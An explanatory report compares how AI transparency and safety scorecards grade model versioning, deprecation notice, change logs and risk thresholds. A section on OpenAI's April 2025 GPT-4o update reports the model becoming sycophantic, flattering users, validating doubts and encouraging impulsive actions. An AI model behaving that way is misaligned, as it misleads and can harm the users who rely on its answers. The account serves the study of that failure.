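Amazon's two answers concern different models, so they do not prove that it withdrew a protocol it once had, but a customer moving from Titan to Nova could find less information in Amazon's own account than before. Amazon seems to have kept numbering its versions. The list of retired models in AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* includes two versions of Nova Reel, a video model, whose identifiers end in "v1:0" and "v1:1". An outsider can guess that the second is a minor update of the first, but can't tell from the numbers alone whether Amazon can alter v1:0 after its release, or how large a change has to be before the number goes up.

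Meta needed very little to satisfy the scorers on versioning, so Amazon probably lost the point because it left out one sentence. It could have written that each version of a Nova model has its own number and that every update gets a new one. Together with the Bedrock stages, that would have covered the same topics as Google's entry.

### Should a platform's policy count?

The Amazon case raises the question of whether a cloud platform's policy can stand in for the developer's, and the notes do not answer it. The platform's policy may matter most to a customer, because someone who uses Nova Premier through Bedrock loses access when Bedrock removes it. Amazon also owns both the model and the platform, and the scorers did not object when Google referred readers to its own cloud platform for details.

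But Bedrock also offers models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and others under the same general policy. If that policy counted for every developer on the platform, Meta would be credited with a deprecation policy it had no part in deciding. AWS warns that its dates apply only to Bedrock and may differ from the developers' own. For models launched on Bedrock before 7 September 2026, the developer, rather than AWS, moves its model into the Legacy stage and sets any higher price for the last months of access.

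Bedrock's policy does not cover every way to use Amazon's model either. Amazon also offers Nova Premier on its own website, nova.amazon.com, and users of that site cannot learn from a Bedrock lifecycle stage how long they can keep using the model there.

A sensible rule would be to count a platform's policy when the developer publicly adopts it for the model and explains which routes it covers. Amazon more or less met the first condition by citing Bedrock in its entry. Meta and DeepSeek met neither. The rule could also apply when a platform adopts a developer's policy. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol follows OpenAI's lifecycle terms on Bedrock, and AWS sets no separate minimum period of availability for it.

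### How much notice customers get

Published policies differ both in the length of notice and in what they promise about it.

| Policy | Minimum notice | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, as quoted in the 2025 index | 6 months | Snapshots stay the same until retirement |
| Bedrock, for models launched before 7 September 2026 | 6 months | At least 12 months between launch and retirement |
| Bedrock, for models launched since then | 6 months or 45 days, depending on the model | An earliest possible retirement date, where applicable |
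| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on Bedrock | OpenAI's own notice period | Exceptions for safety or compliance |

The older Bedrock policy promised at least a year of availability for every model on the platform. Under the newer one, a customer has to check the model card, the page AWS provides on each model, for the earliest retirement date and the length of notice. AWS says most models have the six-month notice period. For a model with the 45-day period, a business has to choose a replacement, test it and switch within that time.

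Once the six-month period begins, new customers cannot adopt the model, and existing customers may lose access if they do not use it for 15 days. A researcher who runs an experiment once a month could therefore lose the model long before its retirement date. Customers can keep using a version they have already fine-tuned (trained further on their own data), but they cannot start new fine-tuning. After retirement, requests to the model fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the developer, and AWS does not automatically move customers to a newer version.

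For models launched under the older policy, the developer can also raise the price after the first three months of notice. A business that needs the full six months may have to pay more for the last three.

The exceptions in OpenAI's terms reflect a conflict. Customers want long and certain notice, but a developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in a model may need to withdraw it at once. If the developer had promised six months' notice in all circumstances, it would have to either keep the flawed model in use or break its promise. The index's notes do not require developers to disclose exceptions, although a customer would want to know when the notice period might not apply.

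AWS's record shows how these policies work in practice, and it includes some or all of four flagships from the 2025 index.

| Model | Start of notice on Bedrock | Retirement from Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 April 2026 | 14 October 2026 |
| Palmyra X5 | 21 September 2026 | 21 March 2027 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30 September 2026 | 30 March 2027 |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | 30 September 2026 | 30 March 2027 |

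Each has six months' notice, whether its developer earned the point (Anthropic and Writer) or missed it (DeepSeek and Meta). Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025, so a business that adopted it that day had less than 17 months before having to replace it on Bedrock. Amazon also gave six months' notice for the Nova models it retired in September 2026, including both versions of Nova Reel. eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* reports that Nova Premier is also close to withdrawal, although AWS's list gives no date for it.

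Some notice periods were much shorter. AWS promises at least six months between the start of a model's Legacy stage and its retirement, but the same page lists five older Claude models with only 31 to 43 days in several Regions, the areas into which AWS divides its data centres. In Mumbai, for example, Claude 3 Haiku entered the Legacy stage on 10 October 2026 with a retirement date of 13 November. Customers there could have anticipated this if they followed news about other Regions, where customers had received the full notice period for the model, starting in March. But a customer in Mumbai who relied on the general promise would have expected to keep the model until April 2027.

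These are AWS's dates for its own platform, so they are not evidence that Anthropic broke its promise to its direct customers. But they show why a published protocol is only a rough guide to how much time a customer will have. A developer earns the point by publishing the protocol, and the scorers do not check whether past retirements followed it.

Mistral has since published more about its 2025 flagship. Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.0* lists the original model from May 2025, an update from August 2025 and a further version from April 2026. It marks all three as active, and its column for retirement dates has no dates yet. A customer can see that the original is still available a year and a half after its release. The table still does not state how much notice Mistral would give before retiring a version, which is the question on which Mistral lost the point.

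### Withdrawing a model that people can download

Retirement depends on the developer or a platform controlling access to the model. That control is only partial for a model with open weights, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running them.

Requests to Llama 4 Scout through Bedrock will fail after 30 March 2027, but a company that has downloaded the weights and runs them on its own computers will be unaffected. Its copy is also a fixed snapshot, since Meta cannot change a file on someone else's machine.

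Versioning is therefore the easier half of the protocol for open weights, but the developer still has to name its releases carefully. If it replaced the files on its download page without changing the model's name, users who downloaded the model at different times could have different weights. Meta describes giving every release a version number, which avoids this problem if the files under an existing number are never replaced. Meta does not say in its entry whether it replaces them.

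Deprecating an open-weight model can mean that the developer stops fixing faults in it, stops recommending it, takes down the official download or closes its own hosted service. A company running its own copy is affected when fixes end, but not when the hosted service closes. Taking down the download may have little effect if others can share the weights. DeepSeek, for example, releases R1 under the MIT licence, which lets people modify the model and build on it commercially.

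Developers can earn the point even if they cannot withdraw their models. IBM, AI21 Labs and Alibaba all did so with flagships that, like Meta's, were released with open weights. Meta, which was marked down for not explaining how it withdraws models, could have explained that it leaves old weights online, fixes faults only in the newest version and announces new versions on a particular page. Users would then know what to expect, and the explanation would arguably meet all four requirements.

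Communication matters more for open weights than for a hosted model when a developer finds a serious flaw. The developer can replace a hosted model for everyone the same day. Once people have downloaded the weights, it can only publish a corrected version and warn them, and the warning will reach only those who know where to look for it.

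## What earns the point for a change log, and why does every developer have it?

A change log records the updates a developer has made to its models, whereas a versioning protocol describes how it plans to update them. Indicator 60 of the 2025 edition covers the change log and is defined by the question "Is there a disclosed change log for the model?" All 13 developers earned the point.

According to Stanford CRFM's notes, a developer earns the point if it "publishes a version-by-version record of new features, fixes, or performance improvements". The word "or" makes this easy to meet, because a record that lists only new features qualifies.

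The example disclosure includes more than the notes require. In it, an imaginary developer gives a date and the name of the new version, says it improved the model's reasoning in technical subjects, and reports that the score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, rose from 62% to 82%. It also links to its past logs. Customers who read this know when the model changed, which version to test and roughly what to expect from it.

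### A thin log and a full one

xAI earned the point with much less. The entry that Stanford CRFM quotes from its release notes begins "Live search is now available on API" and adds one sentence on how to use it. (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which a customer's software sends requests to a model.) The quoted entry has no date and doesn't name a version of Grok. It describes a search tool that works with the model and mentions no change to the model itself.

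That omission matters more for Grok 3 than it would for most models, because xAI said at launch that training was "ongoing, with frequent updates planned over the next few months". Customers therefore had good reason to want a record of those updates. xAI's page may contain better entries than the quoted one, but the scorers mention only new features in their justification.

DeepSeek's entry for R1-0528, its updated R1, is the most detailed of the entries discussed here. The table compares it with xAI's entry and the index's example.

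| | xAI | DeepSeek | The index's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | None | 28 May 2025 | 1 November 2024 |
| Version | None | R1-0528 | A name containing the date |
| Description of the change | Live search | Better reasoning and web design, fewer hallucinations, new output formats | Better technical reasoning |
| Effect on behaviour | None | Four before-and-after scores; a warning about token use | One before-and-after score |
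| New safety tests | None | None | None |

Stanford CRFM also quotes DeepSeek's results on two other tests. The score rose from 71.5 to 81.0 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and from 63.5 to 73.3 on LCB_v6, a second coding test.

Some of DeepSeek's other claims are harder to use. It says it "significantly suppressed" hallucinations, meaning invented facts, but gives no figure. It gives scores of 53.5 for airline tasks and 63.9 for retail tasks, both handled with software tools, but no earlier scores for comparison.

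The entry has no safety results, and the scorers found no risk evaluations for R1 elsewhere. A customer could learn that the new version scored 17.5 points higher in competition mathematics, but not whether it had become more or less likely to help someone write malware.

### Changes to a model, a product and a document

Part of the reason everyone passed is that the scorers accepted more than one kind of record. Three kinds are easy to confuse:

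- **A model change log** records changes to the model, such as DeepSeek's move from the first R1 to R1-0528.
- **Product release notes** record changes to the service around the model, such as xAI's live search. They often announce new models as well.
- **A list of corrections to a system card** records changes to a document about the model.

Anthropic's log is of the second kind. Stanford CRFM quotes entries from the release notes for Anthropic's API. In the entry for 22 May 2025, Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It also tells customers that they now receive a summary of the model's reasoning by default and can try a feature that lets Claude think between uses of software tools. Customers need to know all of this, but only the first item is about new models.

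An entry from February 2025 is harder to classify. Anthropic writes that it has "added vision support to Claude Haiku 3.5", so that the model can analyse images. It is unclear from the entry whether Anthropic changed the model or switched on an ability the model already had. If the model changed, a careful customer would want to repeat their tests on text as well as try the new feature; otherwise, they could probably leave their existing product alone.

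Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model released in November 2025, is an example of the third kind of record. It includes dated corrections that Anthropic has made since publishing the card. Suppose a developer reports a test score of 82% and later corrects it to 80% because someone copied the wrong number. The model hasn't changed, but a reader who mistook the correction for an entry in a model change log would conclude that the model had become slightly worse.

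A list of corrections should not earn the point on its own, because the indicator covers a change log "for the model" and the "fixes" in the notes are presumably fixes to the model. Such a list is still valuable because without it a developer could quietly replace an embarrassing result, but none of the index's eight release indicators awards a separate point for it.

Google combines these records. In its entry for Stanford CRFM, Google says that it updates and dates its model cards when it improves or revises a model, and adds new evaluations, so an updated card can reflect a real change in the model. Google also cites release notes on its cloud platform. The scorers credited a different page, the release notes for the Gemini API, because it lists new features. They gave the point for these product notes, although the model card updates Google described are closer to a model change log.

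### How the other logs qualified

IBM has one of the clearer logs. Its entry for Stanford CRFM lists four releases, each with a date, a short description and a link. Granite 3.1, for example, can take in 128,000 tokens at once, up from 4,000, and the flagship, Granite 3.3, is better at mathematical reasoning and can transcribe speech. IBM gives no score for the improvement in mathematics. The last entry, a preview of Granite 4.0, is dated 5/2/24, although it comes after an entry from April 2025. IBM probably meant 2025, and it still received the point.

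Mistral's quoted entry gives a date (June 2025) and a version (Mistral Small 3.2), but the index scored a different model, Mistral Medium 3. Stanford CRFM reports that, according to the scorers, the log includes fixes and feature changes. The log also gives Medium 3's release date, so it does cover the scored model.

Midjourney, which makes images, earned the change log point for a page on older versions and their features and a blog of updates, according to Stanford CRFM's *Midjourney Transparency Report*. The scorers had considered the same two sources for the versioning protocol but refused that point because neither explained how Midjourney withdraws versions. The results are consistent because a list of past versions records what changed but doesn't set a policy for what happens next.

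Alibaba's entry is the hardest for an outsider to check. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* refers to a change log on GitHub and on documentation pages for Qwen 3, but quotes from neither. The scorers write that Alibaba documents features, fixes and improvements by version, and a reader who wants to confirm this has to find and read those pages.

### Why nobody missed the point

A change log is easy for a developer to publish. A company that sells access to a model has to publish some sort of release notes anyway, because customers can't use a new feature unless they know about it. Companies are also usually happy to announce the three things the notes mention. Training data and plans for future models may be commercial secrets, but an improvement that customers are already using is not much of a secret.

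The results for companies that did not take part fit this explanation. All six earned the point for a change log, although only two earned the point for versioning and only one earned the point for risk thresholds. The FMTI team could find the logs without help because the developers had published them for their customers.

The scorers' leniency also helped every developer earn the point. If they had required a dated entry that named a version of the flagship, the sentence quoted from xAI would have failed. If they had also required a before-and-after measurement for that version, IBM's entry on Granite 3.3 would have failed. If they had required new safety results, none of the entries quoted here would have passed.

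### What a qualifying log can leave out

The notes don't require a developer to record anything that got worse. If an update made a model better at mathematics but less reliable in Portuguese, the developer could earn the point by reporting only the improvement.

They don't require completeness either. OpenAI tells Stanford CRFM that its release notes record "every model update", and the scorers call the log sufficient. But a scorer reading a log sees only the updates the developer chose to include. To find a missing update, someone has to test the model repeatedly and notice that its answers have changed.

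A developer can change how a chatbot answers without changing the model's version, either by editing the standing instructions the chatbot receives before each conversation or by running the model at a lower numerical precision to save money. The notes on change logs cover neither kind of change, although other indicators give points for disclosing the current instructions and precision.

### Testing ChatGPT from the outside

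Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou ran a well-known test of this kind in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They gave the same questions to the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. They could do this because OpenAI offered both versions as fixed snapshots.

The first version of their paper reported some dramatic changes:

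| Test | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly judging whether a number is prime | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Writing code that runs without editing | 52% | 10% |
| Answering sensitive questions directly | 21% | 5% |

GPT-3.5's accuracy on prime numbers rose from 7.4% to 86.8%, while GPT-4's fell. Many people took GPT-4's results as proof that OpenAI had made its best model worse.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both now have roles in the index, disputed that reading. They pointed out that every number in the first test was prime, so a model that couldn't tell primes from other numbers would score 100% by always answering "prime" and 0% by always answering "not prime". They argued that GPT-4 had mostly switched from one habitual answer to the other.

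Chen, Zaharia and Zou later repeated the test with 500 primes and 500 other numbers. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% for the March version to 51% for the June version, close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing. The revised result supports a real decline on this task with this wording of the question, but the fall is 33 points, not 95. The paper attributes part of it to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step.

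The result for code had a simpler explanation. The June version often put formatting marks around its code, and the test counted these answers as failures because the marks stopped them from running, even if the code itself was correct. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that this doesn't show a loss of ability. But the change would still have broken a customer's software if it ran GPT-4's answers directly.

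A change log is most useful for changes like this one. OpenAI could have written that GPT-4 now tends to put formatting marks around code, and customers could have removed the marks with a line or two of their own code. Under the 2025 notes, though, a developer would earn the point for an entry that covers only the new version's features.

### OpenAI's sycophancy update

OpenAI's release notes for 25 April 2025 are the clearest example of a change log that left out the important change. That day, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The notes listed better use of saved memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and subtle changes that made the model more proactive in conversation.

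Users soon noticed that the model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered them and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later acknowledged that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April and published a short explanation the next day.

On 2 May, it published a much longer one, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025). According to this account, OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The standard tests and a trial with a small share of users gave good results. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the model anyway. None of the tests it used to decide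 on a release measured sycophancy.

OpenAI also admitted that it had communicated badly. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, and its release notes did not contain enough information about them. It promised to announce future updates, subtle or not, and to explain known limitations.

The index did not score GPT-4o, but the original entry would almost certainly have earned the point because it had a date and described new features and improvements. OpenAI could hardly have listed sycophancy as a known effect because it had not measured it. A stricter rule on change logs would have helped only if it had also made OpenAI report which behaviours it had tested, so that outsiders could see that sycophancy was not among them.

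More recent entries can still leave customers unsure whether a model has changed. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced a revision of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The revision clarifies, among other things, how an assistant should handle false or unsupported premises, which is closely related to sycophancy. The entry names no model version, so readers cannot tell whether ChatGPT began to treat false premises differently that day.

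### A point that every developer gets

Because every developer earns the change log point, it raises every total by one and doesn't change the ranking or the gaps between scores. Without it, IBM would drop from 95 points to 94 and xAI from 14 to 13, still 81 points apart. The mean would fall from 40.69 to 39.69.

The same reasoning applies to any item, which separates two developers only if one passes and the other fails. Thirteen developers form 78 pairs. If 8 of them pass an item and 5 fail, the item puts 8 × 5 = 40 of those pairs one point apart. If all 13 pass, it separates none (13 × 0 = 0).

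| Indicator | Developers that passed | Pairs it separates, out of 78 |
|---|---|---|
| Change log | 13 | 0 |
| Risk thresholds | 8 | 40 |
| Versioning protocol | 7 | 42 |
| Computing power for the final training run | 2 | 22 |
| Overlap between training and test data | 0 | 0 |

Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports, so the item in the last row can't be used to identify which developer is more transparent either.

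The change log point raises the average release score because every developer earned it. It accounts for 13 of the 72 release points earned across all developers. Without it, they would have earned 59 of the remaining 91 points, or 65% instead of 69%, which is still well above the average for the whole index. The change log is also one of only three release points that Mistral earned, along with those for its roadmap and its terms of use.

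There is a good case for keeping the item anyway, as a minimum standard. If the FMTI team dropped it, a developer could stop publishing its log without lowering its score. Companies do sometimes stop disclosing information, as AI21 Labs did with its training energy use. The item also lets the team mark down a newcomer that changes its model without telling anyone. Buyers benefit too, because knowing that every developer in the index publishes some record of changes helps them see that a supplier without one is unusual.

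Because the scoring is binary, a better log earns nothing extra. The team could fix this by tightening the notes, as Stanford CRFM says it did for several other indicators in 2025. The notes could require each entry to name a version of the scored model, give a date and report any known deterioration. A developer with a record like DeepSeek's would need to add little to pass, while one that publishes only product news would have to start writing about the model.

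## How do other scorecards grade disclosed thresholds and updates?

Some scorecards use graded rubrics rather than binary scoring, so a better disclosure earns more credit. The Future of Life Institute gives companies letter grades in its AI Safety Index. SaferAI, a French risk-management nonprofit, has scored 12 companies' safety frameworks as percentages. Three researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI have proposed a rubric for grading such frameworks, but they did not use it to grade any real ones.

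All three schemes deal with thresholds, but none has an item on a model's versioning protocol or change log, so a developer can earn credit for those only in the FMTI.

### Who scores, and on what evidence

Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute's staff first gathered evidence up to 3 June from company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a survey, which five of the companies answered. The staff then arranged the evidence in grading sheets under 37 indicators in six domains, including safety frameworks.

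Each reviewer gave a company one letter grade, from A+ to F, for each domain they were assigned, rather than grading the indicators separately. The institute set no weights within a domain, so one reviewer could give the most weight to thresholds and another to who has the authority to stop a release. The institute then converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them. It keeps the individual grades confidential.

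SaferAI's method gives partial credit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores each framework on 65 weighted criteria, with 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% possible on each. A company gets 0% if it does not mention the subject, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for meeting the highest possible standard. A promise that a company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may".

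One researcher scored three of the four dimensions, another scored the fourth, and two more checked the results for consistency. They published a score, quotations, their reasoning and suggested improvements for all 780 combinations of company and criterion. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, came third, and the researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped it write its framework.

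They scored only the frameworks and left out system cards and research papers. A company may therefore be more careful than its score suggests, or less careful if it ignores its own policy. News coverage can miss this difference between policy and practice. Semafor covered an earlier round of SaferAI's scores under the headline *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), although SaferAI had scored only documents.

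Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, leave open who should do the grading. They suggest three methods:

- a survey of independent experts, preferably more than 20
- a Delphi study, in which experts grade a framework, read one another's anonymous reasons, discuss them and can then change their grades
- an audit, in which the graders see confidential information and talk to key staff

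Their paper includes a table of grades for five frameworks, but the frameworks are hypothetical.

| Scheme | Who scores | Evidence | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMTI | Two members of the index team | Public information and companies' own reports | 0 or 1 for each indicator |
| AI Safety Index | Seven outside experts | Public documents, news and a company survey | A+ to F for each domain |
| SaferAI's assessment | Four researchers | Safety frameworks only | 0 to 100% for each criterion |
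| Alaga and colleagues' rubric | Whichever experts or auditors apply it | Public documents; in an audit, confidential ones too | A to F for each criterion |

### What the graders look for in a threshold

SaferAI's criteria start from a company's risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept. Ideally, the company states this as a probability and a severity, like the strict risk thresholds that no company in the FMTI disclosed. It then has to turn the tolerance into key risk indicators, which measure how dangerous the model has become, and key control indicators, which measure how well the safeguards work.

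The two should form an "if-then" rule. For example, a company might decide that if its model scores above 60% on a test of laboratory skills, it must keep the success rate of attempts to get round its safeguards below 1%. For full credit, the company must also explain why the 1% limit would keep the risk within its tolerance, and commit to stopping development if it cannot meet the limit.

The safety frameworks domain of the Future of Life Institute's index uses indicators that SaferAI developed. SaferAI also supplied the evidence behind its own scores, but the institute's reviewers do the grading. The two schemes are therefore less independent than they look. If SaferAI's idea of a good threshold is mistaken, both sets of results could be wrong in the same way.

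Alaga and colleagues divide the subject differently. Their rubric has seven criteria and 21 indicators, and thresholds come up under at least three of the criteria:

- **Credibility:** is there good evidence that the thresholds and other measures would keep risk acceptable if the company followed them?
- **Robustness:** has the company left a safety margin, for example by adding safeguards before a model reaches the dangerous level?
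- **Transparency:** are the commitments clear, complete and accompanied by reasons?

The standard for completeness is that a company should publish enough, including the pass and fail criteria for its tests, for someone else to implement its framework independently. OpenAI would struggle to meet this standard because it makes a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has reached a threshold.

Separate grades for credibility and transparency are useful because a threshold can be clear and still be bad. For example, a developer might promise to delay a release if its model scores above 95% on a public test of bioweapons knowledge, on which specialists average 40%. The developer would act only once the model scored far above the specialists.

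The developer would earn the FMTI point because it has disclosed the harm, the scoring and the trigger. It would probably also do well on SaferAI's criteria for measurable thresholds. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether a commitment is present, not whether the company has set it at the right level. A reviewer for the AI Safety Index could give the developer a lower grade, but the grade covers the whole framework, so a reader could not tell from it whether the threshold was vague or just too high. Under Alaga and colleagues' rubric, the developer should get a good grade for transparency and a poor one for credibility.

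### How the companies scored

The graded schemes give different scores to companies that the FMTI treats alike. The table includes every developer in the 2025 FMTI that at least one of the other two schemes covers. "Risk analysis" refers to SaferAI's risk analysis and evaluation dimension, which contains its threshold criteria.

| Developer | FMTI threshold point | SaferAI: risk analysis | SaferAI: overall | AI Safety Index: frameworks, December 2025 | AI Safety Index: frameworks, July 2026 |
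|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 21% | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 1 | 28% | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Google | 1 | 21% | 20% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1 | 27% | 21% | D+ | C- |
| Amazon | 1 | 16% | 18% | Not graded | Not graded |
| xAI | 0 | 21% | 16% | D+ | D |
| Alibaba | 0 | No framework | No framework | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0 | No framework | No framework | F | F |
| Mistral | 0 | No framework | No framework | Not graded | F |

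The dates matter when reading across a row because the grades may cover different documents. For example, SaferAI scored Anthropic's policy from May 2025, while the July 2026 grade covers a later version and a second document that Anthropic wrote to comply with the law.

SaferAI's overall scores are a poor guide to the quality of a company's thresholds. Anthropic comes first overall because of its scores for governance (49%) and for safeguards and monitoring (41%), but on risk analysis it ties with Google and xAI, behind OpenAI and Meta. The risk analysis score is a better guide to thresholds, and the scores for individual criteria are better still.

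Those criteria explain why Meta does slightly better than Google in SaferAI's assessment. Meta describes the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent for each area of risk, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud, and scores 75% for stating its risk tolerance in words. Google refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it and scores 10%. But Google explains better than Meta how its security measures match the dangers, which the AI Safety Index's reviewers also praised.

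The reviewers also gave some credit to companies without a framework. Alibaba and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, both got a D- in July 2026 because they had dedicated safety teams and had signed general safety commitments. xAI, which has a published framework with numerical thresholds, got a D, only one step higher.

IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which all earned the FMTI point, appear in neither graded scheme. Their thresholds cover everyday failures, whereas SaferAI and the institute's reviewers mainly assess how frameworks handle catastrophic risks.

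The median company scored 18% in SaferAI's assessment. Low scores were to be expected because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. Stelling and colleagues estimate that a company could reach 51% by copying the best provision among the 12 companies for each criterion.

That estimate is probably too low. It assumes a maximum of 28% for risk analysis, the score OpenAI already has. Yet OpenAI got only 10% for saying how secure a model must be at each level of danger, while G42 got 90%. If OpenAI copied G42's provision, its risk analysis score should rise above 28%.

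### OpenAI's thresholds under three schemes

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a good case for comparing the schemes because all three sets of scorers had the same version, from 15 April 2025.

OpenAI earned the FMTI point because its framework met all three requirements, on harms, scoring and triggers. SaferAI gave the same framework 28% on risk analysis. The table shows how some individual criteria contributed to that score.

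| What SaferAI's researchers looked for | What OpenAI discloses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A stated limit on harm | Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | At least 50% |
| The acceptable probability of that harm | None | 10% |
| Danger levels described in words | "High" and "Critical" levels for each category | 50% |
| A standard for security against theft of the model | No level that would count as sufficient | 10% |
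| A standard for safeguards against misuse | Goals for resisting manipulation, detecting harmful use and restricting access | 75% |
| Reasons why the safeguards would be enough | Threat modelling, with little detail | 25% |
| A commitment to stop | Halts development at "Critical", but does not mention withdrawing a model already in use | 50% |

OpenAI also has one of the few numerical capability thresholds. A model would reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement if it helped produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustained that pace for several months.

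The FMTI point and the 28% differ mostly because the two assessments ask different questions. The FMTI's notes do not require OpenAI to say how likely a disaster may be or to prove that its safeguards would be enough. SaferAI's researchers marked OpenAI's framework down on both counts. They did not find that OpenAI had failed to disclose what the FMTI asks for.

The AI Safety Index's C+ is not comparable with SaferAI's percentages, though it is higher than they might suggest. A reviewer decides what standard a C+ represents, while SaferAI measures companies against an ideal that none comes close to meeting. The C+ also covers the whole framework, including its governance.

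According to the grading sheets the reviewers used, OpenAI describes most of its thresholds in words and does not clearly link them to particular tests. The reviewers recommended that OpenAI make the thresholds measurable. They also objected that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews test results, and that OpenAI can adjust its requirements in response to competitors.

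SaferAI's researchers gave OpenAI 90% for having an advisory group but only 50% for the group's power to challenge management, because OpenAI's leaders can decide without it. SaferAI's results show both scores, while the AI Safety Index combines judgements like these with everything else into a single letter grade.

### A threshold with no consequence

xAI's framework of August 2025 illustrates what partial credit can add. xAI is concerned with events that cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, a more precise description than most of its competitors give. It also set a numerical limit for biological and chemical risks, which it tests using questions developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. But the institute's reviewers found no procedure that connects a breach of a threshold to a decision about release, and called the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

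Under a strict reading of the FMTI's notes, this framework would score 0, because xAI discloses the harm and the scoring but not what would lead it to block, delay or change a release. A more lenient scorer might give it the point because xAI says it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risk is serious enough. Neither score would show that xAI discloses numbers but no procedure for acting on them.

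SaferAI gave xAI 50% each for its limit on harm and its heavily hedged commitment to shut down a system, but only 5% for the dimension that covers safeguards. The December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* also credited xAI with quantitative thresholds but criticised the lack of a link to safeguards.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta's newer framework, from April 2026, includes numerical test results that decide whether a model counts as high-risk for some cyberattacks, but no specific performance thresholds for chemical and biological risks. A company can earn the FMTI point with thresholds for cyberattacks alone, because the notes do not specify how many kinds of harm the thresholds must cover. A reviewer who knows the field can mark down the omission, as one did by calling Meta's coverage of chemical and biological risks inadequate.

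The result of a binary item also depends heavily on the pass mark. On SaferAI's criterion for stating a risk tolerance in words, which is scored as a percentage, eight of the 12 companies would have earned a point with a pass mark of 25%, but only three with a pass mark of 50%. SaferAI's readers can try both pass marks, while readers of the FMTI can see only the result of the one its team chose.

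### The price of judgement

Graded schemes require more judgment from scorers. An FMTI scorer has to decide whether a company has disclosed a threshold, which is usually not hard. A SaferAI researcher also has to decide whether a company has addressed a subject "partially" (25%) or "moderately" (50%), and Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable people could disagree about this.

Such disagreements can affect the ranking. If all 65 criteria counted equally, raising one from 25% to 50% would add 25 ÷ 65, or about 0.4 points, to a company's overall score. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point, so three borderline decisions could put OpenAI first. The real weights are not equal, but a one-point lead is still fragile, unlike the 26-point gap between Anthropic and last-placed Cohere.

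Because SaferAI publishes its reasoning, a reader who disagrees with a score can change it and see the effect. The AI Safety Index is much harder to check. Four of its July 2026 results show why.

The reviewers lowered xAI's framework grade from a D+ in December 2025 to a D in July 2026, although xAI had not updated its framework since August 2025. Between the two grades, two reviewers left the panel and one joined. The remaining reviewers may also have raised their standards as models became more capable. Readers cannot tell which of these lowered the grade.

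Anthropic's framework grade rose from C+ to B- even though the company had dropped its commitment to unilaterally pause development if its safeguards fell short. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that four leading companies had weakened such promises. The reviewers thought Anthropic's new framework was the most detailed of all, which may have outweighed the weaker promise. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't see whether the critical reviewer lowered theirs.

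OpenAI's overall score fell by 0.03 points, from 2.31 to 2.28, which lowered its grade on the scorecard from C+ to C. The boundary seems to be 2.3, the value of a C+. A small difference can therefore change the result on a graded scale too, though the jump is smaller than the one between 0 and 1 on a binary scale. Elsewhere in the same report, the institute still gives OpenAI's overall grade as C+.

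**A D- can mean that a developer has not published a framework.** Alibaba received a D- for safety frameworks without having published one, and readers could mistake the grade for a judgment of a weak framework. By contrast, when FMTI scorers give a zero for thresholds, they include a sentence explaining what they did not find.

Binary items are easier to check than letter grades. Anyone can use the FMTI's notes and the published entry to check a point in a few minutes, and two scorers working separately agreed on about nine entries in ten. Checking a letter grade would require a new panel of experts, who might well disagree with the first. Alaga and colleagues warn that graders may find the six levels of their own rubric hard to tell apart, and that few people have the expertise to apply it credibly. They suggest that anyone who grades frameworks by survey could publish the variance along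 with the average, which would be an easy improvement for the AI Safety Index.

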